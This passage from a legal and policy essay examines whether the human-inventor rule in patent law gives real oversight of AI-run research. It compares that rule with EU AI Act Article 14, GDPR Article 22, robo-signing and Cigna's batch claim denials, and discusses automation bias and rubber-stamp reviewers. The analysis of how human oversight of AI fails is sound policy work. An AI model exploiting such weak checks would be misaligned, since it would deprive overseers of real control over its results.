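The same physicist would be very useful with a weaker system. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 34 of the 50 problems, or 68%. At that rate it would make 32 errors in 100 calculations. She would correct 16 of them and make three or four correct answers wrong, leaving about 19 errors. Her rates of success and error are invented for illustration, but at other rates too, a larger share of a reviewer's objections will be wrong as the system makes fewer mistakes.

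Approval also becomes less informative. One of Astra's answers has a 98% chance of being right before she looks at it and about a 99% chance after she approves it. For the weaker system, her approval would raise the chance from 68% to 80%, but her signature would look the same in both cases.

The physicists in TheoPhysEval sensibly treated disagreement as a reason to redo the work instead of assuming that the human was right. A laboratory can often do better still by running another experiment. But rechecking only disagreements will not reveal mistakes that the expert and the AI system share. Shared mistakes are more likely here because some of the specialists used AI when they prepared their solutions.

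Stopping an experiment is also different from changing an answer. If a chemist halts a run because she wrongly believes two reagents will explode, the company loses a day, but if she is right, she may save someone's life. A reviewer whose objections are usually mistaken can therefore still be worth having for safety, even when she should not make the final decisions about the chemistry.

TheoPhysEval covers only calculations with definite answers. Chandra and colleagues think people are still needed to choose worthwhile problems and set the direction of research, and they find that AI agents are not good at switching to a related, easier problem when the original proves too hard. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* also reports that AI agents made considerably less progress on open problems in physics than in mathematics. For now, an experienced scientist may add more by asking whether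 an experiment is worth running than by checking the arithmetic afterwards, although choosing a good problem does not make her an inventor under US law.

### Which findings apply to inventors

Expertise reduces automation bias but does not reliably remove it, and this finding seems the most likely to carry over. Very experienced radiologists were still vulnerable in one of the two studies that compared levels of experience, and there is no obvious reason chemists would differ. The danger of omission errors should carry over too, especially for results outside the patent's claims, because an inventor has no legal reason to study those results.

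The size of the effect probably does not carry over to inventors. A radiologist in an experiment rates an image quickly and moves on, while an inventor may spend months with one compound, can order more tests, and finds out whether it works. These advantages should make her better at catching the machine's errors about that compound than the mammography figures suggest. They help much less with the thousands of results she sees only as rows in a table.

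The effect of an inventor's stake in the patent is harder to assess, because the participants in these experiments had no comparable interest in whether the machine was right. An inventor may gain money or status if the result holds up, which could make her check it more carefully than a radiologist in an experiment would, but could also make her slower to accept evidence against it. A company could reduce this second risk by having someone who will not be named on the patent repeat the key experiment.

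The accountability studies suggest that the inventor rule holds people accountable for the wrong thing. Students made fewer errors when they had to justify their accuracy or overall performance. An inventor has to justify where the idea came from, which she could do truthfully for an enzyme whose measurements were wrong. An employer could easily hold her accountable for accuracy too, but patent law does not require it.

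How far the remaining evidence applies to inventors depends on how courts interpret conception. If an inventor must have formed the idea herself, she will often have her own view to compare with the machine's output, like people in the experiments who answer first. If she can qualify by understanding a finished answer, she is like the radiologists in Dratsch's study, who saw the suggestion before making up their minds. In Germany, the person who set the problem may never review the answer, so there may be no reviewer for these findings to apply to.

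Testing inventors directly would be fairly easy. Researchers could plant errors in an AI system's proposals, tell half of a group of chemists that they will be named as inventors on any resulting patent, and compare how many errors each half finds.

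## Other laws that require a human decision, and how they have worked

Until somebody runs an experiment like that on inventors, the record of other laws offers some guidance. Several laws make a legal result depend on a person's decision. Lawmakers wrote them because they wanted someone to use judgment, which was never the point of the inventor rule. Two well-known examples from the European Union are Article 14 of the AI Act, which covers oversight of high-risk AI systems, and Article 22 of the GDPR, the data protection law, which covers decisions that computers make about people. Two older American requirements, for sworn statements in foreclosure cases and for doctors' review of insurance claims, have failed publicly.

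### Article 14 of the AI Act

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the official text as amended in July 2026, companies must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people who do the overseeing must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and notice when it behaves unexpectedly;
- remain aware of automation bias;
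- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In Elena's laboratory, such an overseer could remove a dangerous mixture from the plan or stop a run.

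Article 14 names a psychological bias, which is unusual for a law, but it only requires that overseers can stay aware of it. Training about the bias did not stop people missing events in the flight experiments, so awareness may solve only part of the problem. The article is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though lawmakers can waive this for police and border authorities.

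It is also unclear how a regulator would check that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A regulator would need an experiment to find out whether people press a stop button in time, because a checklist could confirm only that the button exists.

Article 14 has no track record because nobody has to comply with it yet. It was due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) moved the date to December 2, 2027 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Lawmakers said that technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late.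 Most systems already on the market by those dates will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

### Whether the AI Act covers laboratories

Article 14 probably does not apply to an AI system that plans experiments, for two separate reasons.

The first is the research exemption in Article 2(6), which the 2026 amendments left in place (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act does not apply to AI systems or models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Molecule.one's platform, Maria, might qualify. Gemini 4 would not, because Google built it for many purposes. According to Recital 25, an explanatory passage in the Act, any other AI system used in research remains subject to the Act (AI Act Explorer). The combination of Maria and Gemini 4 is harder to classify. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal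 Deployment in the EU AI Act* that the exemption covers "AI systems or AI models", which leaves open what happens when a general model is part of a system built only for science.

Lawyers also disagree about whether a company's research on its own products counts as scientific. Pistillo argues that it often does not when AI companies use their own models in-house. EU chemicals law makes a similar distinction. It defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up a manufacturing process. Under those definitions, Elena's early experiments would count as scientific research, but her company's pilot plant would not. However, the comparison comes from an argument about AI development and may not apply to enzymes. Pistillo also acknowledges that the GDPR's broad interpretation of scientific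 research includes applied and privately funded work.

EFPIA, the European drug industry's trade association, takes the broad view that AI tools used only for medicines research are exempt. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion. Pinsent Masons' *Pharmaceutical companies face wait on EU AI regulation question* described the official position as unclear in August 2025. Interoperable Europe, a European Commission website, reports that stakeholders have asked for more guidance, particularly on pre-clinical research.

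The second reason is stronger. EFPIA argues that even if the exemption fails, most of these tools are not high-risk, and Article 14 covers only high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, is a safety component of such a product, or has one of the listed uses. Designing molecules is not one of these uses, which the law firm Cuatrecasas groups into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

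Some laboratory AI could still fall under similar rules. An AI system that stops a robot arm when a person comes too close has a safety function, and the 2026 amendments require the Commission to add matching requirements to EU machinery law by August 2028. A system that only chooses which reagents to mix has no such function. The draft guidelines would also treat a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider promotes it for every kind of work without clearly excluding high-risk uses. A chemist might then get a system with Article 14's oversight features because somebody else could use it to screen job applicants, though features designed for recruiters might not help her much.

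Other laws require a person at particular points, such as a responsible investigator for a clinical trial or, in the EU, a qualified person to certify each batch of a medicine before sale. For research in general, the European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026) hold researchers ultimately responsible for scientific output, but they are not binding. The inventor rule is therefore one of the few general laws that require a person's involvement in automated research.

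### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the GDPR, which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still insist that a human intervene. Article 22 covers decisions about people rather than inventions, but the word "solely" has caused a problem that also arises in patent law, which is deciding how much human involvement is enough.

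Green (2022) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that, read literally, Article 22 does not apply to a decision with any human involvement, even nominal. This gives organisations a reason to add someone who rubber-stamps the computer's answer. A company with an AI-generated invention has a similar reason to name someone as the inventor. Article 14 does not create this incentive, because under the Commission's draft guidelines a high-risk system stays high-risk however many people are involved, as Cuatrecasas explains. Regulators have tried to fix Article 22 through guidance. Green quotes European data protection authorities as saying oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture".

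In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union made the rule harder to avoid. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was poor. The judges were also concerned about a gap in protection if SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, because SCHUFA could explain the score but would have had no duty to, and the lender usually could not explain it.

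The Court focused on what had settled the outcome rather than on who had formally made the decision. A judge in a patent case could similarly reason that Elena's choice adds little if she always accepts the enzyme that the system ranks first. But "draws strongly" is a vague test, and applying it requires evidence of how often people depart from the computer's answer. The ruling also does not make the lender's staff any better at predicting who will repay.

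### Green's argument, and some replies

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by computer, 14 emphasised human discretion, and seven required "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that the policies share two flaws.

The first is that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. Besides the research on automation bias, Green cites evidence that people who overrule algorithms often do so in the wrong cases. In several parts of the United States, for example, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which inflated detention rates.

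The second flaw follows from the first. If oversight does not work, requiring it makes a faulty system look safe and shifts the blame for its mistakes to the person overseeing it. Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, though he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the chief, who chose to use the system, and the companies that supplied it were more responsible than the detectives.

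An inventor could end up in the detectives' position. If Elena's enzyme produced something toxic, her company could point out that she had sworn she was its inventor, even though she had not chosen the AI system or decided how many experiments it ran each night.

One reply to Green is that much of the evidence comes from officials who try to predict what people will do and may never learn whether they were right. A judge who detains a defendant cannot find out whether that person would have committed a crime if released, whereas a chemist who doubts a machine's prediction can often test it. Green also reports some contrary evidence. For example, child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of their algorithm's errors. Green calls it an "open empirical question" how far better design could improve oversight.

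A weak check can also be worth having if nobody relaxes other checks because of it. The main question seems to be whether people do. Green gives striking examples of officials who used human oversight to defend a poor system, but the examples do not show how often that happens, or whether those officials would have rejected the system if the law had not given them that excuse. For the inventor rule, the danger is that people will treat a patent as evidence of safety. Regulators who approve medicines do not, but investors and the public might.

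Green still wants algorithms to be supervised, and proposes an alternative called institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify its use, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval. Patent law does not require similar evidence that inventors catch mistakes.

### Robo-signing

In many American states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home. It usually supports its case with an affidavit in which an employee swears to have personal knowledge of the debt. After the housing market collapsed in the late 2000s, lenders needed huge numbers of these affidavits.

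Jeffrey Stephan signed foreclosure affidavits for GMAC Mortgage. He testified that he signed about 10,000 documents a month, which would leave less than a minute for each in a 160-hour month. He admitted that he had not checked much of what he was swearing to, and that he had not signed in front of a notary, despite statements in the documents that he had. People called this practice robo-signing.

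The practice came to light because a few homeowners contested their foreclosures. Thomas Cox, a retired lawyer volunteering for a homeowner in Maine, questioned Stephan under oath in June 2010. That September GMAC halted evictions in 23 states, and other large lenders soon suspended foreclosures. In February 2012 five of the largest mortgage companies agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states. A court later sentenced Lorraine Brown, who had run a company called DocX, to five years in prison for a scheme in which its staff forged signatures on more than a million mortgage documents.

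Federal regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files and found that the borrowers had been seriously behind on their payments, though a small number of the foreclosures should not have gone ahead. This helps explain why the practice lasted, since a signature that adds nothing causes few visible problems when the conclusion it approves is nearly always right. The same would be true if a chemist approved a very accurate AI system's results without reading them.

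The affidavits also show how little a formal oath can achieve. Like an inventor's declaration, they exposed the signer to criminal penalties for lying, yet people signed them by the thousand. The case fits Green's argument about blame less well, because the companies bore most of the cost, rather than the employees who signed.

### Cigna's bulk denials

Many states require a doctor to review an insurance claim before the insurer rejects it as medically unnecessary. In March 2023 the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, were rejecting claims without opening the patients' files. A system called PXDX compared each test or procedure with the diagnoses for which Cigna would pay for it, and flagged any mismatch. Doctors then signed off on the denials in batches, and a former Cigna doctor said a batch of 50 took ten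 seconds. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete". It said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine tests and automatically approved claims with the right diagnosis codes. It also said that the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care, and that PXDX was simple sorting software, not AI. Refusing to pay for an inexpensive test after treatment is less serious than refusing to treat someone, and a mismatched code may be a good reason to reject a claim, but Cigna's response doesn't explain what a doctor could contribute in 1.2 seconds.

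The reporters relied on internal documents and former employees. They also described how Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, contested Cigna's refusal to pay for his blood test and eventually won. Cigna estimated in internal documents that only about 5% of people would appeal. After the report, a committee of the US House of Representatives asked Cigna for information, and patients sued. In 2025 a federal judge dismissed some of their claims and let others proceed. California passed a law in 2024 that reserves such denials for licensed health professionals and lists what they must consider. Cigna's reviewers were already licensed doctors, so the list is probably the more useful part.

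In both cases, somebody who had lost money refused to accept the decision, and simple arithmetic then showed that the reviewers could not have done their job. An auditor could do the same arithmetic for a laboratory that recorded who approved what and when. But an unsafe experiment may have no victim to complain until after an accident.

### Scores on the five conditions

The table scores each requirement on the five conditions of real oversight, from 0 (missing) to 2 (largely met). The scores are rough judgments. Those for the US inventor rule and Article 14 are based on what the law requires, while those for the two sign-offs are based on what people reportedly did, which makes the first two look better by comparison. Article 14 would also score 0 in a laboratory it does not cover.

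The failed sign-offs happen at the right time and give the reviewer some formal power, both of which a law can easily specify. They don't ensure that the reviewer pays attention or has a motive to review carefully, and Article 14 is weakest on the same two conditions.

| Condition | US inventor rule | Article 14 | Foreclosure affidavits | Cigna's reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In time | 1: the idea can come before the experiments, but perhaps also after them | 2: people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use | 2: employees signed before the court ruled | 2: doctors signed before Cigna refused to pay |
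| Power | 0: an inventor needs no authority to stop anything | 2: overseers must be able to override or halt the system | 1: employees could in principle refuse to sign | 1: doctors had the formal decision, but handled it in batches |
| Knowledge | 1: an inventor must know the claimed invention, but not the other experiments | 2: overseers must be able to understand the system's limits and output | 0: employees swore to facts they had not checked | 1: doctors had medical training but did not open the files |
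| Attention | 0: nobody has to watch the research or check the results | 1: overseers must be able to stay aware of automation bias, which may not stop them missing errors | 0: the volume left less than a minute per document | 0: doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds per claim |
| Motive | 1: a patent rewards a product that works, but also gives the inventor a reason to believe in it | 0: the article does not address overseers' incentives | 0: the employer needed signatures quickly | 0: the insurer saved money on each denial |

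## Proposals to change the inventor rule, judged by their effect on oversight

The inventor rule works poorly as an oversight law, but most people who want to change it are seeking patents that survive in court, honest applications or more inventions. Their proposals would still affect oversight, because each one changes how much a company gains by giving a person an inventive role.

### Keeping the rule as it is

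Robert Plotkin, a patent attorney, defends human-only inventorship in an article for Bloomberg Law. He argues that patents exist to motivate people to invent and disclose their inventions, and that an AI system does not respond to exclusive rights or profits. He also thinks the rule does little harm, because somebody has to design, configure and instruct every AI system, so there is "always at least one human inventor behind the AI curtain" whom a company can name.

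Both arguments have gaps. The company that runs the AI system responds to profits, so a patent could motivate it whoever is named as the inventor. Designing or instructing a system often does not amount to conception. In the USPTO's transaxle example, Maverick oversaw the creation of the AI system but was not an inventor of what it designed. Plotkin's claim fits Germany's causal contribution standard better than American law. He also accepts that if machines ever make human inventors obsolete, it may be time to consider abolishing the patent system.

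The rule can also be justified as a safeguard, because it gives a company with a valuable American patent at stake a reason to involve a person before the invention is complete. Dornis (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Innovation*, argues that modern patent law should not provide social protection of the kind Queen Elizabeth I reportedly gave when she refused a patent on a knitting machine because it would ruin people who knitted by hand. He was writing about jobs, but a safety measure in patent law has a similar problem, since it covers only what somebody wants to patent. That is a good reason not to design an oversight law this way, but a weaker reason to repeal an existing rule that may do some good.

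### Filing without a human inventor

Goldstein and Holman want Congress to let the owner of an invention apply for a patent without naming any inventor. This would remove the danger that an AI system's contribution leaves an error nobody can correct. Companies can already apply in their own names in the United States, but they must identify the inventors and get their rights from them. Under the proposal, Congress would:

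- replace "individual" with "inventive entity" in the patent statute's definitions of an inventor and a joint inventor;
- repeal Section 115, which requires inventors' names and declarations;
- let any "legal or equitable owner" of an invention apply, even if no human inventor transferred the rights.

Without these changes, they expect more trade secrecy and less investment in new drugs. Both write in a personal capacity but work at Sterne Kessler, whose documentation scheme is meant to make the present rule workable. They see no constitutional barrier to the changes. James Madison wrote of the claims of "individuals" when he defended the Constitution's patent and copyright clause, but the appeals courts that ruled against Thaler on patents and copyright relied on statutes.

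The idea has some precedent. Israel and Austria do not require applicants to disclose an inventor, and according to the Artificial Inventor Project, Cyprus and Monaco have reported that they accept companies as inventors.

The main difficulty is deciding who owns the invention. If Elena's laboratory finds an enzyme without anyone's help, the owner could be the company that runs the laboratory, the developer of the AI model or whoever owns the computers. The phrase "legal or equitable owner" works only if some other law has already settled this.

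Thaler and his lawyer, Ryan Abbott, propose naming the AI system as the inventor and giving the patent to the system's owner. Their project argues that this would encourage companies to build inventive AI and disclose what it finds. Most of the cost of developing a drug comes from clinical trials, so a company needs a patent just as much when a machine found the drug. The project also argues that people who claim inventions they did not make are unfair to real inventors, even if taking credit from a machine does not wrong the machine.

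Either proposal would end the legal reason to give a person an inventive role. Thaler and Abbott's version is slightly better for oversight because the patent would show that a machine made the invention. A customer or regulator who read it would know to ask who had checked the work. Under Goldstein and Holman's version, the patent could omit the machine's role.

Goldstein and Holman also considered a smaller change, which would keep named inventors but stop courts from invalidating a patent because AI had conceived some or all of the invention. They rejected it because it might tempt people with no claim to inventorship to exaggerate what they did. For oversight, it would probably be the worst option, because companies would still have to name an inventor but would risk much less if the name was false.

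### A weaker right for AI-generated inventions

Dornis thinks the idea that only people invent is already obsolete. In practice, he writes, American law gives the patent to whoever first recognises a machine's result as an invention, which contradicts the law's premise. He would openly protect inventions made by machines, but less strongly, with a right modelled on the short-term "petty patents" of several other countries. The patent office would not examine whether the invention was new or obvious, so an owner who sued a competitor would have to prove that it was new and not obvious. Protection would last ten years at most, and perhaps much less. Competitors who made the same invention independently could be free to use it.

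The right would belong to the AI system's user, meaning whoever has the power to decide how to use the system. A drug company knows what its new molecule is worth, while the AI model's developer may not. Dornis argues that developers would still profit from the inventions, because they could charge more for systems whose users keep them. In an employer's laboratory, the right would go directly to the employer.

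American Action Forum's *Is AI an Inventor Under Patent Law?* adds a reason to weaken patent protection, pointing out that a 20-year monopoly becomes harder to justify as AI reduces the cost of discovery. It mentions prizes as an alternative.

This reasoning is weaker for medicines than for kitchen gadgets. Drug companies interviewed for the Japan Patent Office's study *AI発明の保護に関して* (2026) said that even if AI found a compound without human involvement, turning it into a medicine would take huge investment and many experiments. A ten-year right that began at filing could expire before the drug reached patients. Dornis accepts that the term may have to vary by product. Electronics and communications companies had the opposite worry, which supports giving AI-generated inventions no patent at all. They feared that rich foreign AI developers would obtain enormous numbers of patents if such inventions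 qualified.

Dornis also worries about "intellectual debt", a borrowed term for using things that work without knowing why. A company patented aspirin's main ingredient in 1898, and scientists took more than seventy years to explain how it affects the body. Dornis fears that AI systems will build on one another's unexplained inventions until nobody can predict when they will fail. Neither the present inventor rule nor his proposed right would do much to prevent this, and American law does not even require inventors to know whether their idea will work.

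### Candour or involvement

Requiring a company to name a human inventor gives it a reason to fabricate a human role in the research, but also a reason to keep a real one. Dropping the requirement would remove both reasons.

The minor device from the earlier example has a patent worth $500,000, which the company has a 0.03% chance of losing over a false name. The table shows what the company could expect to keep if a real inventive contribution by an engineer would cost $20,000 and a weaker right would be worth half as much as a patent. It ignores fines and damage to the company's reputation.

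| Rule | Admit that AI made the invention | Name a false inventor | Pay for a real contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current US rule | $0 | $499,850 | $480,000 |
| Owner files without an inventor | $500,000 | No reason to | $480,000 |
| Weaker right for AI-generated inventions | $250,000 | $499,850 | $480,000 |
| Current rule, plus checks that catch one false name in ten | $0 | $450,000 | $480,000 |

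Under the current rule, a company that cared only about money would lie about who invented the device. If it could file without naming an inventor, it would tell the truth and leave the engineer out, unless her work added at least $20,000 to the device's value. The weaker right alone would not change the company's behavior, because it would still earn almost twice as much by lying.

Checking makes the biggest difference. Any system that caught more than 4% of false names would make the real contribution the best choice, since the company would then expect to lose more than $20,000 by lying. But this works only if the company plans ahead, because once the machine has finished the invention, it may be too late for the engineer to contribute. The company would then have to choose between lying and telling the truth. With the weaker right available, telling the truth would be more profitable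 only if the checks caught more than half of false names. It therefore seems much easier to get companies to involve people than to get them to admit that they didn't.

### Counting other kinds of human work

Lawmakers could also keep the rule but change what counts as a contribution. Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose this in *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* for cases where nobody can separate the human and machine contributions, even with reasonable records. The inventor of record would be the person who orchestrated the work and reduced it to practice, even if the AI system produced the crucial insight.

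Orchestrating research is closer to supervising it than conceiving an invention is. Someone who directs a team of AI agents and makes sure the result works has to follow the project, and may get no credit under the present US test. But a manager could also claim to have orchestrated research that she merely ordered and paid for. Crediting orchestration would help oversight only if courts required evidence of the decisions the person made during the project.

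Japan's government has raised a similar idea. Its 2025 intellectual property programme lists people who might count as inventors when AI helps to create something: developers who select training data, people who write prompts, and people who review the AI system's output (Yabe, 2025, *AI as an Inventor of Patents?*). If reviewers could qualify, patent law would reward checking for the first time, but companies would also have a reason to call anyone who clicked "approve" a reviewer.

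The programme leaves open whether AI itself could be an inventor and asks a patent policy panel to consider the question. In the DABUS case, Japan's Intellectual Property High Court said that the legislature should decide whether AI inventions deserve patents and whether the right should be the same as for human inventions. SOFTIC, a Japanese software law centre, reports that the judgment became final when the Supreme Court dismissed Thaler's appeal on March 4, 2026. The government sought public comments on its next programme until January 7, 2026, and MLex's *Japan patent panel to revisit AI, cross-border invention rules* reports that the panel is taking up AI again.

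In the patent office's study, eight of the 11 companies and research institutes interviewed saw no need to change the test of inventorship. Many wanted official guidelines, but many feared that a clearer test would show that some of their inventions had no inventor. The sample is small, but it suggests that vague rules do not always make companies more careful. They may instead make it easier to patent inventions to which people contributed little.

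### Disclosure and records

Another proposal would require applicants to disclose how they used AI, or to record who or what produced each part of the invention. The Japanese study found no such duty in Japan, the United States, Germany, China, South Korea or at the European Patent Office. Most of the companies opposed creating one. They said it would add work, that patent departments might not get accurate information from their own scientists, and that applicants might not be honest. Some thought that as AI does more of the work, such a duty could become necessary to reduce the risk of false information in patents.

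Their doubts about honesty are reasonable as long as the human-only rule stands, because a company with an AI-generated invention would have to disclose evidence that would invalidate its own patent. If owners could file without naming an inventor, they would have little to lose by disclosing how the invention was made. Honest disclosure is therefore easiest to get under the proposals that do least to keep people involved.

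In June 2026, South Korea's patent office published a guide for applicants who use AI, described in Herald Business' *IP Office publishes guide on proper patent filing in the AI era*. Anyone who just gives an AI system general instructions and files the output cannot get a valid patent. If examiners have reason to doubt that there is a real inventor, they can issue a notice of grounds for rejection and ask for proof, such as a research notebook or an inventor confirmation form. The notebook could be good evidence of what someone did, but the form may be only one more signature. Examiners also need a reason for doubt before they ask, so they may miss an applicant who lies carefully.

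The guide also warns companies not to trust AI-generated results. The office will reject an application for a drug or material if nobody has tested the AI system's proposal by experiment, and passing off AI-generated data as real can lead to criminal charges. *韓国知的財産ニュース 2026年7月後期* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese trade agency JETRO, lists a crackdown the following month on fake experimental data in Korean applications. These measures address whether the AI system's results are correct, which the inventor rule does not. But a robot could run the required experiment, so the measures don't guarantee that a person will think about the result.

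More rules may follow. In November 2025 the South Korean government said it would develop criteria for assessing AI's contributions (MLex, *South Korea to define IP rights for AI content*, 2025). Dornis notes that in 2018 experts from the world's five largest patent offices considered their existing systems adequate for AI. But in June 2026 the same offices were planning a joint response to the intellectual property problems AI raises (JETRO, 2026). A committee of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, has been collecting decisions on AI as an inventor from its members.

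### Test cases

Shchetynin and colleagues propose an experiment in which companies, universities, patent offices and others create test cases that reflect how people now invent with AI. They prefer this to waiting for disputes to arise, because AI may change faster than courts can rule. The experiment would also show whether officials and industry agree about how much a person must contribute.

Getting useful rulings could be hard. If a test application named a plausible person, the US patent office would presume that the name was correct, and there would be nothing to appeal. The applicants would have to volunteer doubts about their own inventor, as Thaler did, or sue one another, but American federal courts refuse to decide staged disputes between parties who want the same result. Thaler's campaign began in 2018 and still has not established, in the United States or Britain, how much a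 person must contribute to count as an inventor.

A clear ruling could reduce human involvement if the court let people qualify as inventors just by understanding a finished result, or increase it if the court required more. The organisers could also use the test projects to study whether inventors catch an AI system's errors, an experiment that has not yet been done.

### Safety rules outside patent law

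Lawmakers who want people to supervise automated research could require it directly. American workplace rules already require laboratories that use hazardous chemicals to have a safety plan stating which operations need advance approval. Institutions that receive National Institutes of Health funding for recombinant DNA research must have a biosafety committee with at least two outside members, and the committee must approve many of the riskier experiments before they begin.

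Unlike the inventor rule, these rules require approval before dangerous work begins. Reviewers can refuse approval, and some of those on the biosafety committee are independent. The rules also cover experiments that fail and compounds that nobody would patent.

Workplace rules, biosafety rules and review committees also have gaps. The workplace rules protect employees, so they may require less of a laboratory with hardly any employees. A company that takes no federal money can generally avoid the biosafety rules. A committee that approves a project may not know about experiments that an AI system adds later. For a self-running laboratory, the committee would need to approve limits, such as permitted reagents and temperatures, and the system would have to stop and ask for approval before exceeding them. Research funders could impose similar conditions, along with a duty to report accidents,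 but only on laboratories that seek their funding.

AI law could also cover private laboratories. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act describes roughly the right kind of overseer, but it probably does not apply to AI systems that plan experiments. Lawmakers could extend it to them, but would still need a way to keep overseers attentive and motivated.

Liability might strengthen the motive for oversight. Alongside their patent proposal, Mukherjee and Chang suggest making organisations pay for harm from AI systems under strict or no-fault rules, so that victims need not prove who was careless. Elena's employer could then not escape liability by pointing to her signature. It would also have reason to worry about the most harmful compound its laboratory makes, not just the most profitable one. Liability works less well for harm that nobody can trace to the laboratory, or that costs more than the company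 can pay.

Patent law could still encourage companies to keep reliable records, for example through prior-use rights. These rights let a company keep using an invention that it was already using, or preparing to use, when someone else applied to patent it. Most companies in the Japanese study thought the rights should cover AI-generated inventions, and some legal experts pointed out that a company might need to preserve the AI system and its data to prove its prior use. A full log would then protect the company even if it showed that no person had the idea.

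A patent office could go further and require each application to include a sealed copy of the research log, which a court or accident investigator could open if necessary. The company could not delete awkward parts later. But if an AI-generated invention still could not get a patent, the company would have a strong reason to leave those parts out before sealing the log.
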